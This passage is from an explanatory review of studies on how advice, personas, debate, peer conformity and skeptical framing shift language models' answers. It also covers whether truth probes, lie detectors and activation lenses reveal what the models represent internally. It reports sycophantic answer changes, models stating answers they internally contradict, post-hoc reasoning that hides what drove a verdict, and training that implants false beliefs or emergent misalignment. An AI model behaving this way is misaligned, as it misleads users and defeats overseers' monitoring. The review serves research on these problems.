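For example, if a model is 90% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy gives the opposite answer, the model's confidence should fall to 79%, so it should keep its answer. If the adviser is 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-way question, the advice should not change the model's confidence.

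Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight. When its own answer was hidden and the adviser was 50% accurate, it changed more than half of the answers in which its initial confidence was below 0.77. That threshold rose to 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%. Some of these changes would have happened without advice, because Gemma sampled its answers partly at random. But the sampling doesn't affect its confidence, which fell 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule after opposing advice and rose only 1.10 times as much as it should have after agreeing advice.

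The advice came from one other model, not from the user or a majority of other agents, so this isn't a direct measure of sycophancy. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model would overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and suggest that Gemma is generally oversensitive to contradiction. If so, a model can change its answer too easily even when there is no user to please.

Gemma tended to keep its own answers, while models in *Challenging the Evaluator* gave way more often in a conversation that contained their own earlier answer. These results may be compatible because the experiments varied different things. Kumaran and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only what the model could see of its earlier answer. The follow-up condition in *Challenging the Evaluator* added both a visible answer and a message from a user, and the message may have had a stronger effect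 than the tendency to keep the answer.

### Choosing a side that suits the judge

Changing position can also be a sensible way to carry out a task. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what models said about a question before giving them a reason to say something else. They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its prior view. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after a rewording.

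The prompt then told the model that it would have to convince a judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. In one condition, the prompt described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's prior view. For example, if a model had put duty before revenge, the prompt might describe the judge as vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. In the other condition, the prompt did not describe the judge's character.

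The models rarely abandoned their prior view when the prompt described no judge. They did so significantly more often when it described one (p < 0.0001), both with and without an expected opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often with one.

Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but instruction-following explains it at least as well. The prompt set the goal of convincing the judge and winning, and choosing the side the judge already favors is a good way to do that. The model wasn't asked which answer was right during the debate, so its prior view, recorded separately, is better evidence of its judgment. That view differed from the side it chose, which shows that a position taken to win a debate reveals little about what the model thinks is right.

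The researchers also made each model argue both sides, and a separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided the winner. They included the judge's persona only in the debaters' prompts and asked Haiku to be analytical and objective. All four debaters won more often when they argued for their prior view.

This suggests that a model's own position limits how well it can argue the other side, but the judge's own views may explain the result instead. Across repeated debates on the same question, Haiku, the judge, chose the same side about 85% of the time, no matter which models were arguing. Haiku probably agreed with the debaters on many of the questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, in which case the side they preferred would win more often whoever defended it. Questions on which two debaters have opposite prior views would be a fairer test, because each could argue the side that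 the other favors.

GPT-5-chat compared arguments a model had written for its prior view with arguments the same model had written against it, without knowing which were which. It usually judged that the arguments against the prior view were clearer and more relevant and cited more evidence. This is one evaluator's preference, but it suggests that a well-made rationale may not reflect the model's own judgment.

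### Four levels of doubt about settled science

When a user only voices doubt, a shift in the model's position would look like sycophancy or a change of mind, not obedience. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested this kind of pressure on three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), using questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution that have a clear scientific consensus. Some items asked about an established fact, such as the human cause of recent warming. Others presented a common myth as the user's own claim, which the model should correct.

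The question in each item stayed the same while the user's stance varied between neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical and strongly skeptical. The paper reports 135,000 responses, but its breakdown of 22,500 for each model on each topic adds up to 202,500.

A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how faithfully it stated the consensus, and on how far it created a false balance between the consensus and its rejection. Faithfulness was near the maximum and false balance near the minimum at every level of doubt, so the verdicts stayed the same as far as this scale can show.

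The wording did change. The researcher counted phrases that assert the consensus, adjusting for length. In Llama's replies about climate change, the rate of these phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly skeptical one. Phrases that hedged or suggested a false balance did not become more common. Llama moved away from the skeptical user's view, whereas a sycophantic model would have softened its position. A user who was merely concerned had almost no effect, so the doubt itself seems to have mattered.

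Qwen's rate of assertive phrases rose by 0.054, yet the paper classifies the model's response as "surface hedging", meaning that its tone softened while its position held. Both can be true only if the replies became gentler and more assertive at once. Mistral's rate barely changed, moving by 0.002.

Phrase counts measure tone, so another model also compared Llama's replies to the neutral user with its replies to the strongly skeptical user, and chose the reply in each pair that asserted the consensus more strongly. It chose the reply to the skeptic in 63.6% of pairs (p = .007). The paper treats this as proof that Llama's stance changed, not just its style. But forceful wording alone could make a reply seem to assert the consensus more strongly, so the safer conclusion is that Llama gave the same verdict in stronger terms.

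The pattern didn't carry over to vaccines. With a skeptical user, Llama used more assertive phrases about climate facts (+0.112) and when correcting climate myths (+0.133). For vaccines, the rate rose by only 0.049 on facts and fell by 0.050 on myths, so Llama corrected vaccine myths less firmly when the user seemed to doubt vaccines. This doesn't mean that it endorsed the myths, since the measure only counts phrases. Qwen's increase on facts was about the same for vaccines (0.061) as for climate (0.065).

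The results were different again in a five-turn conversation about climate change, in which the user became steadily more skeptical and ended with conspiracy theories. Llama's average assertiveness score fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54, because a rise of 0.50 on myths partly offset a drop of 0.38 on facts. On some facts, the score fell from the maximum to the minimum. Qwen's overall average fell by 0.22, and Mistral's rose by 0.17. These results are based on few items, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

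The stability on single questions seems to conflict with what Nogueira and colleagues found, which is that some much larger assistants gave in when a user argued with them about vaccines, climate and evolution. The type of pressure may explain the difference, because a model can concede many points one at a time over five turns of argument, whereas a doubtful tone makes no points to concede.

### Why an unmoved verdict is ambiguous

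*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* used probes on the three models to tell whether a steady model had resisted the user's doubt or failed to register it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Here, the probe had to predict whether the user was neutral or strongly skeptical.

The probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer of both Llama and Qwen, but its best accuracy in Mistral was 72%. Guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that Qwen encoded the doubt but did not change its position, whereas Mistral looked steady because it barely encoded the doubt.

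The difference between the models is probably real, since the 95% intervals don't overlap (58% to 83% for Mistral and 93% to 100% for the others). But intervals this wide imply only about 50 test cases per model. A more flexible type of probe did even worse on Mistral, at 46%, and the paper presents this as a sign that there was no hidden signal to find. With so few cases, the flexible probe may just have overfitted. Mistral also became more assertive over five turns of doubt from the user, so it must have processed that doubt in some form.

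A probe can show that activations contain information about the doubt, but not that the model used this information to write its reply. To test that, the researcher used activation patching, copying Llama's internal state from the run with a neutral user into the run with the strongly skeptical user. If that state controls the response to doubt, the reply should become like the one to the neutral user. This happened for 50% of items, and for 83% of those on which the two replies had differed before patching.

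The effect was not statistically significant (p = .39), although the percentages look promising. The check that the method worked was also inconclusive, because injecting the state changed nothing until the researcher raised it to full strength, and then only slightly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the layer causes Llama's response.

The longer conversations also suggest that registering the doubt does not make a model's position more durable. The probe separated the two kinds of user perfectly in Qwen's activations, yet Qwen's position weakened the most over five turns of sustained pressure. Mistral became firmer, even though its activations showed the poorest separation.

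A model can also fail to respond to advice without any sign of resisting it. In the latitude experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered the questions about as well as the others but did not follow the adviser. Kumaran and colleagues left it out of further analysis because it couldn't use even good advice. A tester who looked only at its low sensitivity to opposing advice might have called it independent.

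Testers without access to a model's activations can still learn from the reasons it gives. In the bus-lane example, the new objections show that "Be skeptical" affected what the model wrote, even though the verdict stayed the same. If neither the verdict nor the reasons change, the tester should try a framing that ought to change the model's answer, such as a valid objection or an adviser with 100% accuracy. If the model ignores those too, the fact that it ignored the doubt in the original prompt isn't evidence of good judgment.

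### Does arguing a side leave a trace?

Debates and devil's advocate prompts would be less useful as checks if they changed the model's later answers. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a position, had them debate or undergo persuasion for up to ten rounds, and then asked the same question again. Half of the 60 questions were moral dilemmas, and the other half were requests that one model would accept and another refuse. For the requests, a change of position is a change in willingness to help.

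In a debate, two models took sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's position, for example by supplying facts or appealing to empathy. The researchers recorded stated positions and actions, such as whether the model would move a ventilator to a new patient. The table shows the share that changed, and its persuasion columns give the results for persuasion by facts.

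| Model | Position after debate | Position after persuasion | Action after debate | Action after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |

Some of these answers would have changed on a plain rerun, particularly on close dilemmas, but GPT-5 changed its answers often enough that noise is unlikely to explain most of the changes. After a debate, GPT-5 moved 29.2 points away from its original side on a scale from 0 to 100. The changes in the models' actions also suggest that they did more than repeat the last thing they had heard. In the persuasion task, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted their stated positions early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

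We can't tell from the debate results whether arguing a side caused the change, because each debater also read its opponent's arguments. The persuasion task allows a rough comparison. If defending a position made a model more likely to keep it, as the bias toward its own answers would suggest, debate should change fewer positions than persuasion. GPT-5 did change position less often after debate, at a rate of 54.7%, compared with 60.8% to 72.7% under the five persuasion techniques. DeepSeek V3.1 changed slightly more often after debate, and the other two models showed no consistent difference. A direct test would have a model write arguments for an assigned side with no opponent, then compare its next verdict with that of a model that had only read the same arguments.

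Geng and colleagues asked their final questions immediately, with the whole conversation still in the prompt, so the trace they measured may exist only in that text. Because a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, a new one without the debate or a saved summary of it would start without the trace. But if a user asks for the case against the bus lanes and then, in the same conversation, for an honest verdict, that case is still in the prompt when the model answers.

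## Does a role change what the model internally represents as true?

When a model is told to answer as Darwin, it writes what Darwin would have said, so its text can't show whether the role changed anything else. Researchers have therefore looked at the model's activations. The probe for user doubt described earlier used activations to predict the user's stance, whereas a truth probe uses them to separate true statements from false ones. Researchers often call what such probes find the model's internal belief, meaning what probes and follow-up tests suggest the model represents as true. The term doesn't imply that the model has a mind.

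### How a truth probe works

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements of simple fact. They ran the model on each statement and recorded the activations at its last token in one of the model's layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. If h stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, a statement's raw score is

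s = w · h + b.

Raw scores have no natural unit, and a change in the format of the prompt can shift all of them. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescaled them, using the average score of false statements, m_F, and of true statements, m_T:

calibrated score = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

A statement's calibrated score is 0 if its raw score equals the average for false statements, and 1 if it equals the average for true ones. If those averages are −6 and 4, a raw score of −1 becomes 0.5. This means the raw score is halfway between the two averages, not that the statement has a 50% probability of being true. Individual statements can score below 0 or above 1. The lift is a statement's calibrated score after an intervention minus its calibrated score before it.

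The probe was trained on plain-text statements, but the personas needed a chat format, so the researchers checked whether it still worked there. They computed the AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. But it fell to chance in Llama's layers 24 to 30, and some of the Llama results come from layer 30.

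### Fifteen historical personas

The personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers collected 120 claims that are false today but that the persona would have believed, such as the claim that an ether carries light waves. They matched these by topic with 120 false claims that the persona would have rejected. Comparing the two sets shows whether a role makes the model represent all false claims as truer, or only those the persona would have believed.

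They created personas in four ways. The two lightest were a system prompt and example answers from the person's biography. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on 300 answers given in character. The fourth, character training, first trained the model to match a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment, where a model gives harmful answers on unrelated topics too.

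| Training | Lift, Llama | Lift, Qwen | Claims defended, Llama | Claims defended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 17% |
| Character training | +0.124 | +0.089 | 62% | 42% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 43% |

The claims-defended columns come from a separate test. The conversation began with the model asserting a claim, the user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", and a judge model decided whether the model stood by it. Llama fine-tuned on in-character answers defended 14% of the persona's false beliefs, compared with 65% of claims that were true in the persona's day and are still true.

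The lifts are not directly comparable, although they suggest an order from shallow to deep. Elsewhere the paper describes the +0.124 for character training as the rise in the persona's false beliefs relative to the matched falsehoods, measured at layer 30. The contrast is clearer at layer 56, with a probe retrained on each model, where this relative rise was +0.201 for character training and −0.029 for in-character answers.

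The misaligned Llama's lift of +0.28 is the average for the two categories that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The average lift over all 13 categories is about +0.11. The 56% defense rate covers all 13 categories, including plain factual errors. The misaligned models often defended those errors too, even though Llama's lift on them was only +0.01. Defending a claim is therefore weak evidence that the model represents it as true.

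The two measures agree somewhat in the models fine-tuned on in-character answers. These models defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% with scores one standard deviation above.

### What a system prompt changes on its own

A system prompt is the method closest to ordinary framing, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The prompt gave the persona's identity, era, style of speech and limits of knowledge. When asked for its name, birthplace and other personal details, Llama answered in character every time and Qwen did so 96.3% of the time. The prompt had less effect on the model's stated outlook. When Llama was asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge model rated its answers 59 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 87 after fine-tuning on in-character answers.

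Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes what a model says but has little effect on what it represents as true. The prompt did have some effect, since it raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs relative to those of the matched falsehoods. At layer 30 of Llama, adding the prompt lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, including true ones, but scores fell by 0.91 for the persona's false beliefs and by 1.88 for the matched falsehoods. At layer 56, the difference between the two changes was +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

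The system prompt's gap of +0.86 appears to be in raw units, so it can't be compared directly with the lift of +0.05. The same table gives a gap of +0.56 for character training, which the paper reports elsewhere as +0.04 on the calibrated scale, using the original model's probe. If the same conversion applies, the system prompt's gap is about +0.06. For Qwen, the paper reports a calibrated gap of +0.033, but the gap was positive for only 9 of the 15 personas, which could easily happen by chance. The prompt therefore seems to have caused a small, consistent shift toward the persona's view in Llama and perhaps none in Qwen.

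In Llama, the system prompt lowered the scores of truths the persona would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s, but not measurably more than the scores of truths the persona would have accepted. Only character training lowered scores specifically for the rejected truths.

Part of the effect may come from added text about people and history rather than from the role. The researchers tested this for the personas built from example answers. In Llama, 32 answers about the right person produced a gap of +0.88, compared with +0.67 for answers about other people and +0.33 for neutral facts. The Llama readings come from layer 30, where the probe had failed its check in chat format. In Qwen, only answers about the right person produced a positive gap.

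Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to tell the persona's false beliefs from the matched falsehoods. It was right 95% of the time, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). This suggests the model can represent what Darwin would have believed separately from what is true. Consistent with this, models often withdrew a claim when challenged while still speaking in character.

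### What else a truth probe can pick up

A probe trained on true and false statements learns whatever separates them, which may not be truth. True statements are usually more plausible, more likely to appear in text, and more like what a helpful assistant would say. In Llama, the personas' false beliefs already scored about 0.38 on the calibrated scale before any training. The matched falsehoods scored about the same, so the fact that people once believed the claims doesn't by itself explain the score. The probe seems to separate true from false less sharply on historical topics than on the simple facts it was trained on.

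*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests such confusions directly, using 8,916 short answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models answered each question once as a helpful assistant and once under a persona prompt, such as "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer." The study kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as an assistant and wrongly in character.

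With this data, a probe can look accurate just by detecting which prompt preceded the answer, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In another test, only the wrong answer followed the prompt's instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUC for four of the ten probes on Llama.

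| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Chat statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

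When the correct answer broke the formatting rule, the first probe ranked it higher in only 7% of comparisons, so the probe was tracking whether an answer followed instructions far more than whether it was true. A role prompt sets up the same conflict, because a model told to play an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth follows its instructions by giving the false answer.

This first probe is the closest to the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, though the training data differ. Obedience may matter less in the Sturgeon experiment, because it presented each statement in the user's turn and didn't ask the model to answer anything. But von Klinski and colleagues also tested prompts saying that a character privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. On those prompts, the plain-statement probe had an AUC of only 0.621, so its output partly reflected the character's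 belief instead of the truth. A probe with this weakness would exaggerate the effect of a persona, so the small shift in Llama may involve no change in what the model represents as true. The weakness is less likely to explain the main finding, that the persona's falsehoods stayed close to other falsehoods.

Von Klinski and colleagues object that presenting statements in the user's turn doesn't show whether the model would make those claims itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they placed the statements in the model's own turn, though the model still hadn't written them.

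The last probe in the table was trained on questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, with answers labeled by factual correctness. Under the persona prompt, the probe ranked the true answer above the persona's answer in 97.6% of comparisons. This is the best evidence that a short role prompt leaves the model's default answer readable in its activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some directions in a model's activations track truth across many domains and others only within one, and that the general ones are useful for detecting falsehoods but poor at changing what the model writes. It also found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, separates sycophantic lies from other kinds of falsehood. A probe trained on facts about cities may therefore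 miss a model that agrees with a user against its own default answer.

### When the reading follows the role

In longer role-play, a probe's reading itself can reverse. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions about basic science. When they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too, putting false answers on the "true" side. Like von Klinski and colleagues, they then added reversed cases to the training data so that the new probe would follow the facts rather than the expected behavior.

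Even the new probe reversed on some questions after role-play conversations. In one, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Afterward, the probe classified false answers about chakras as true, while its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general ones. Gemma hadn't written this conversation, which suggests that reading a role in the transcript is enough to cause these changes.

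The reading also switched back and forth when the transcript showed two copies of a model arguing for and against their own consciousness, matching whichever side the model was playing. It hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing, because a real change of belief wouldn't reverse with every turn of a debate.

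These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.976 that von Klinski and colleagues report, since both probes were trained on answers that contradicted an instruction. The length of the role-play may explain the difference, because von Klinski and colleagues used one short prompt and one question, and they say they didn't test longer conversations. Model size may matter too, because the reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. A stable reading under "You are a flat-earther" therefore doesn't guarantee that the reading will stay stable after ten turns of arguing for a flat Earth.

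### A premise that no one states

Another way to look for a hidden disagreement is to read a fact that the model needs for its answer but never writes. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used statements such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To complete this with "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, a step the researchers call the bridge. They kept only statements where the model knew both steps and the final answer. This left 3% to 9% of the facts, depending on the model.

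The model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", like the confederates in Solomon Asch's experiments on human conformity. A moderator asked the model to answer again. Neither "Spain" nor "Italy" appeared in the conversation.

Ni and Zou read the bridge at the last token before the second answer, using the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens has a matrix that records how, on average, a change in that layer's activations affects the model's final layer. Multiplying the layer's current activations by this matrix and then applying the model's output step ranks every token in the vocabulary. The ranking shows which words the activations make the model more disposed to produce, even if it doesn't produce them.

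A reading counts as a hit if "Spain" is among the top 100 tokens, out of 128,000 or more. The researchers subtracted the hit rate of a control bridge, such as another country unrelated to the conversation, and averaged the results over layers chosen in advance. A result of 0.85 could mean that Spain was in the top 100 in 90% of readings and the control in 5%. The table covers only cases in which the model adopted the peers' answer. In the last two columns, "(answer submitted)" replaced the model's first answer.

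| Model | Adopted peers' answer | Original bridge above control | Adopted, first answer hidden | Bridge above control, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three models, the activations still pointed to Spain when the model wrote "Rome". Qwen3.5-4B's 0.85 is the most striking result, but it comes from only 54 cases because the model rarely gave way. Using the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100 reduces its result to 0.12 and the others to zero.

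Hiding the first answer made three of the four models adopt the peers' answer more often. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma 3 12B kept its answer more often when that answer was visible. Llama adopted the peers' answer less often when its first answer was hidden, dropping from 90% to 71%.

The models represented the bridge even when their first answer was hidden, and also when they had never given one. They can therefore compute it from the question alone, because reading "the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" is enough to bring up Spain. So the bridge's presence doesn't show that a model has retained its first answer. It suggests that the model has understood the question, but not necessarily that it has concluded the answer is Madrid.

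A second result supports the same conclusion. Models that adopted the peers' answer also represented the peers' bridge, Italy in the example, at 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 above control in the first three models. If representing a premise were the same as believing it, these models would on average believe both sides. Ni and Zou state that "dissent" means a represented premise, not a belief.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still affect the answer, by pushing the activations toward the original bridge. At the best strength they tried, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B (8% with a control bridge) and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B (9% with a control bridge). The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. These tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the strength after seeing the results.

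A low reading is even harder to interpret. In another condition, a coordinator ordered the model to state a given wrong answer whatever it believed. The models did so almost every time, and the original bridge fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the others, although the order gave no reason to think the wrong answer was true. A model can follow such an order without working out its own answer, so the bridge may never appear. The same could happen with "Argue against this claim", so a missing premise there wouldn't show whether the model had changed its judgment.

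Reading the hidden answers didn't make the group more accurate either. In free debates among three copies of a model, Ni and Zou counted the answer the lens ranked highest as each copy's vote. After the first exchange, the majority of these votes was no more accurate than the majority of stated answers in any of the four models.

### Prompting and training compared

A prompt can also supply a false fact instead of a role. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used either a system prompt or training to give Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They wrote 20 system prompts with Claude's help and used the most convincing one for each fact. For training, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

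Training and prompting both made the model use the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when the model was told that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, agreement with the false fact fell only slightly in the trained model and substantially in the prompted one. Prompted models also often abandoned the fact in a four-turn debate, and their internal representations of it differed from those of genuine knowledge. Even after training, false facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, stayed fragile and distinguishable from real knowledge.

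The instruction to answer from first principles is the closest these experiments come to "Be skeptical". But it also included a statement that the model had learned something false, which gave the model a reason to doubt as well as a stance to take. A prompted model may simply have followed the newer of two instructions. The test shows that a second prompt can easily undo a first one, but it doesn't show how a skeptical instruction affects a model's ordinary knowledge.

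Training does not always have a deeper effect than prompting. Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning on in-character answers barely moved the truth probe. The amount of training doesn't explain this. With 7,049 examples each, Llama models trained on bad medical advice had a lift of +0.44 and defended 46% of their false claims, while those trained on answers in the character of Ada Lovelace had a lift of +0.17 and defended 3%. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play training gets a model to play a character it could already play, whereas training on harmful advice changes its wider picture of the world.

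Training can also make a model answer as if a false fact in its prompt were its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, placing each fact in a special tag in the prompt. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the original model treated it as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. These rates count only answers that don't mention the tag as a source, because wording such as "the provided facts state" shows that the model is openly following the prompt.

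Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the model's activations. In the original model, these words surfaced far more often with a false fact in the tag than with no fact at all. In the trained model, they surfaced about as often with a false fact in the tag as with a true one. The trained model's belief in a tagged falsehood was still weaker than a belief implanted by training on that single fact, and the model gave it up more often when a user pushed back. But the result shows that a prompt's internal effect depends on how the model learned to treat prompts. A developer who trains a model to take roles or background facts seriously could make the same system prompt change what the model represents as true more than it did in the Llama and Qwen models tested here.

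### Skeptical prompts and contested questions

Neither Sturgeon and colleagues nor Ni and Zou tested a skeptical instruction. A historical persona comes with a set of beliefs, and the scripted peers named a specific wrong answer, but "Be skeptical" supplies no particular false claim whose probe score could rise. If it asks for a stricter standard, the model can be right to change its verdict while the probe reading stays the same, so this result need not mean that the model was saying something it represented as false.

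The method also fits uncertain claims poorly. Truth probes are trained on statements for which the model has a firm answer, such as which country a city is in. Whether a survey of 400 commuters shows that bus lanes shortened trips depends on how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion. The training data contain no claims that a good judge would call 80% likely, so a calibrated score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily correspond to that level of confidence.

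Contested value questions raise a more basic problem because nobody can supply the labels a probe needs. Researchers have trained or tested probes on moral statements, but only where they could assume an agreed answer. Lampinen and colleagues trained an "ethics" probe on yes-or-no questions, and it reversed on opposite day just as the factual probe did. In the misalignment tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, the "true" statements include one that torture is morally reprehensible in all circumstances. Such labels record a consensus, or the researchers' own view of one. On abortion or wealth taxes, where a user might most want to know whether a persona changed the model's view, such a probe could at best show how close a statement is to those its makers labeled as right.

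## Do the written reasons produce the verdict, or does the verdict come first?

If a model settles on its verdict before it writes any reasoning, a prompt could change every sentence of the reasoning without changing the verdict. In the bus-lane example, the model would reach "supported" from the claim and the survey, then write about comparison cities and fuel prices because the prompt asked for doubt. Those objections would be a post-hoc rationale that had no effect on the verdict.

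An early verdict can explain why framing so often leaves verdicts unchanged only if the framing has little effect when the model settles on that verdict. The words "Be skeptical" are already in the prompt when the model starts to write, so they could lead it to settle on "not supported" straight away.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models can write plausible reasons that omit the cue that led to their answer. The same year, Lanham and colleagues found that how much an answer depends on the written reasoning varies with the task and the model. In newer experiments, researchers have tried to find out when the answer is fixed, either by reading the model's activations or by interrupting its reasoning.

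### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social act is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the colon, before it had written anything.

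Their probe is simple. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activations and w. As with the truth probes, the AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups. The table averages the results over the five models and compares them with the accuracy gain from reasoning.

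| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sports | +9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the probe predicts answers best where reasoning helps least. The four averages fit this only loosely because reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, but the sports answers were much easier to predict. Within the logic task, the relationship is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the most predictable answers (0.878), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable ones (0.688). The 2B model was right only 62% of the time, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses, which no probe could predict well.

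An answer can also be predictable before the model has settled on it. If a model usually judges plausibility correctly, a probe that detects only how plausible a sentence sounds will predict most of its answers. To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations as it wrote. This flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. However, adding a large random direction also flipped about half the answers, as one would expect if it had reduced the model to guessing. In a separately tested reasoning model, neither w nor a random direction flipped many answers.

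The steered models often wrote reasons to match the new answer. In one case, a push toward "yes" led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These look like reasons fitted to a verdict, but the steering continued through the whole text, so it could have changed the reasoning first, which could then have changed the answer.

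*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a choice of action. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open models trained to reason at length, had to decide whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service. The questions came from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. A logistic regression probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. These early predictions matched the probe's predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

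Part of this accuracy may come from the request rather than a decision. Some When2Call prompts offered no tools, and a probe that detected this could predict "no call" whether or not the model had already decided. The steering results are more informative. The table shows how many of 100 decisions flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model | When2Call: call removed | When2Call: call added | BFCL: call removed | BFCL: call added |
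|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

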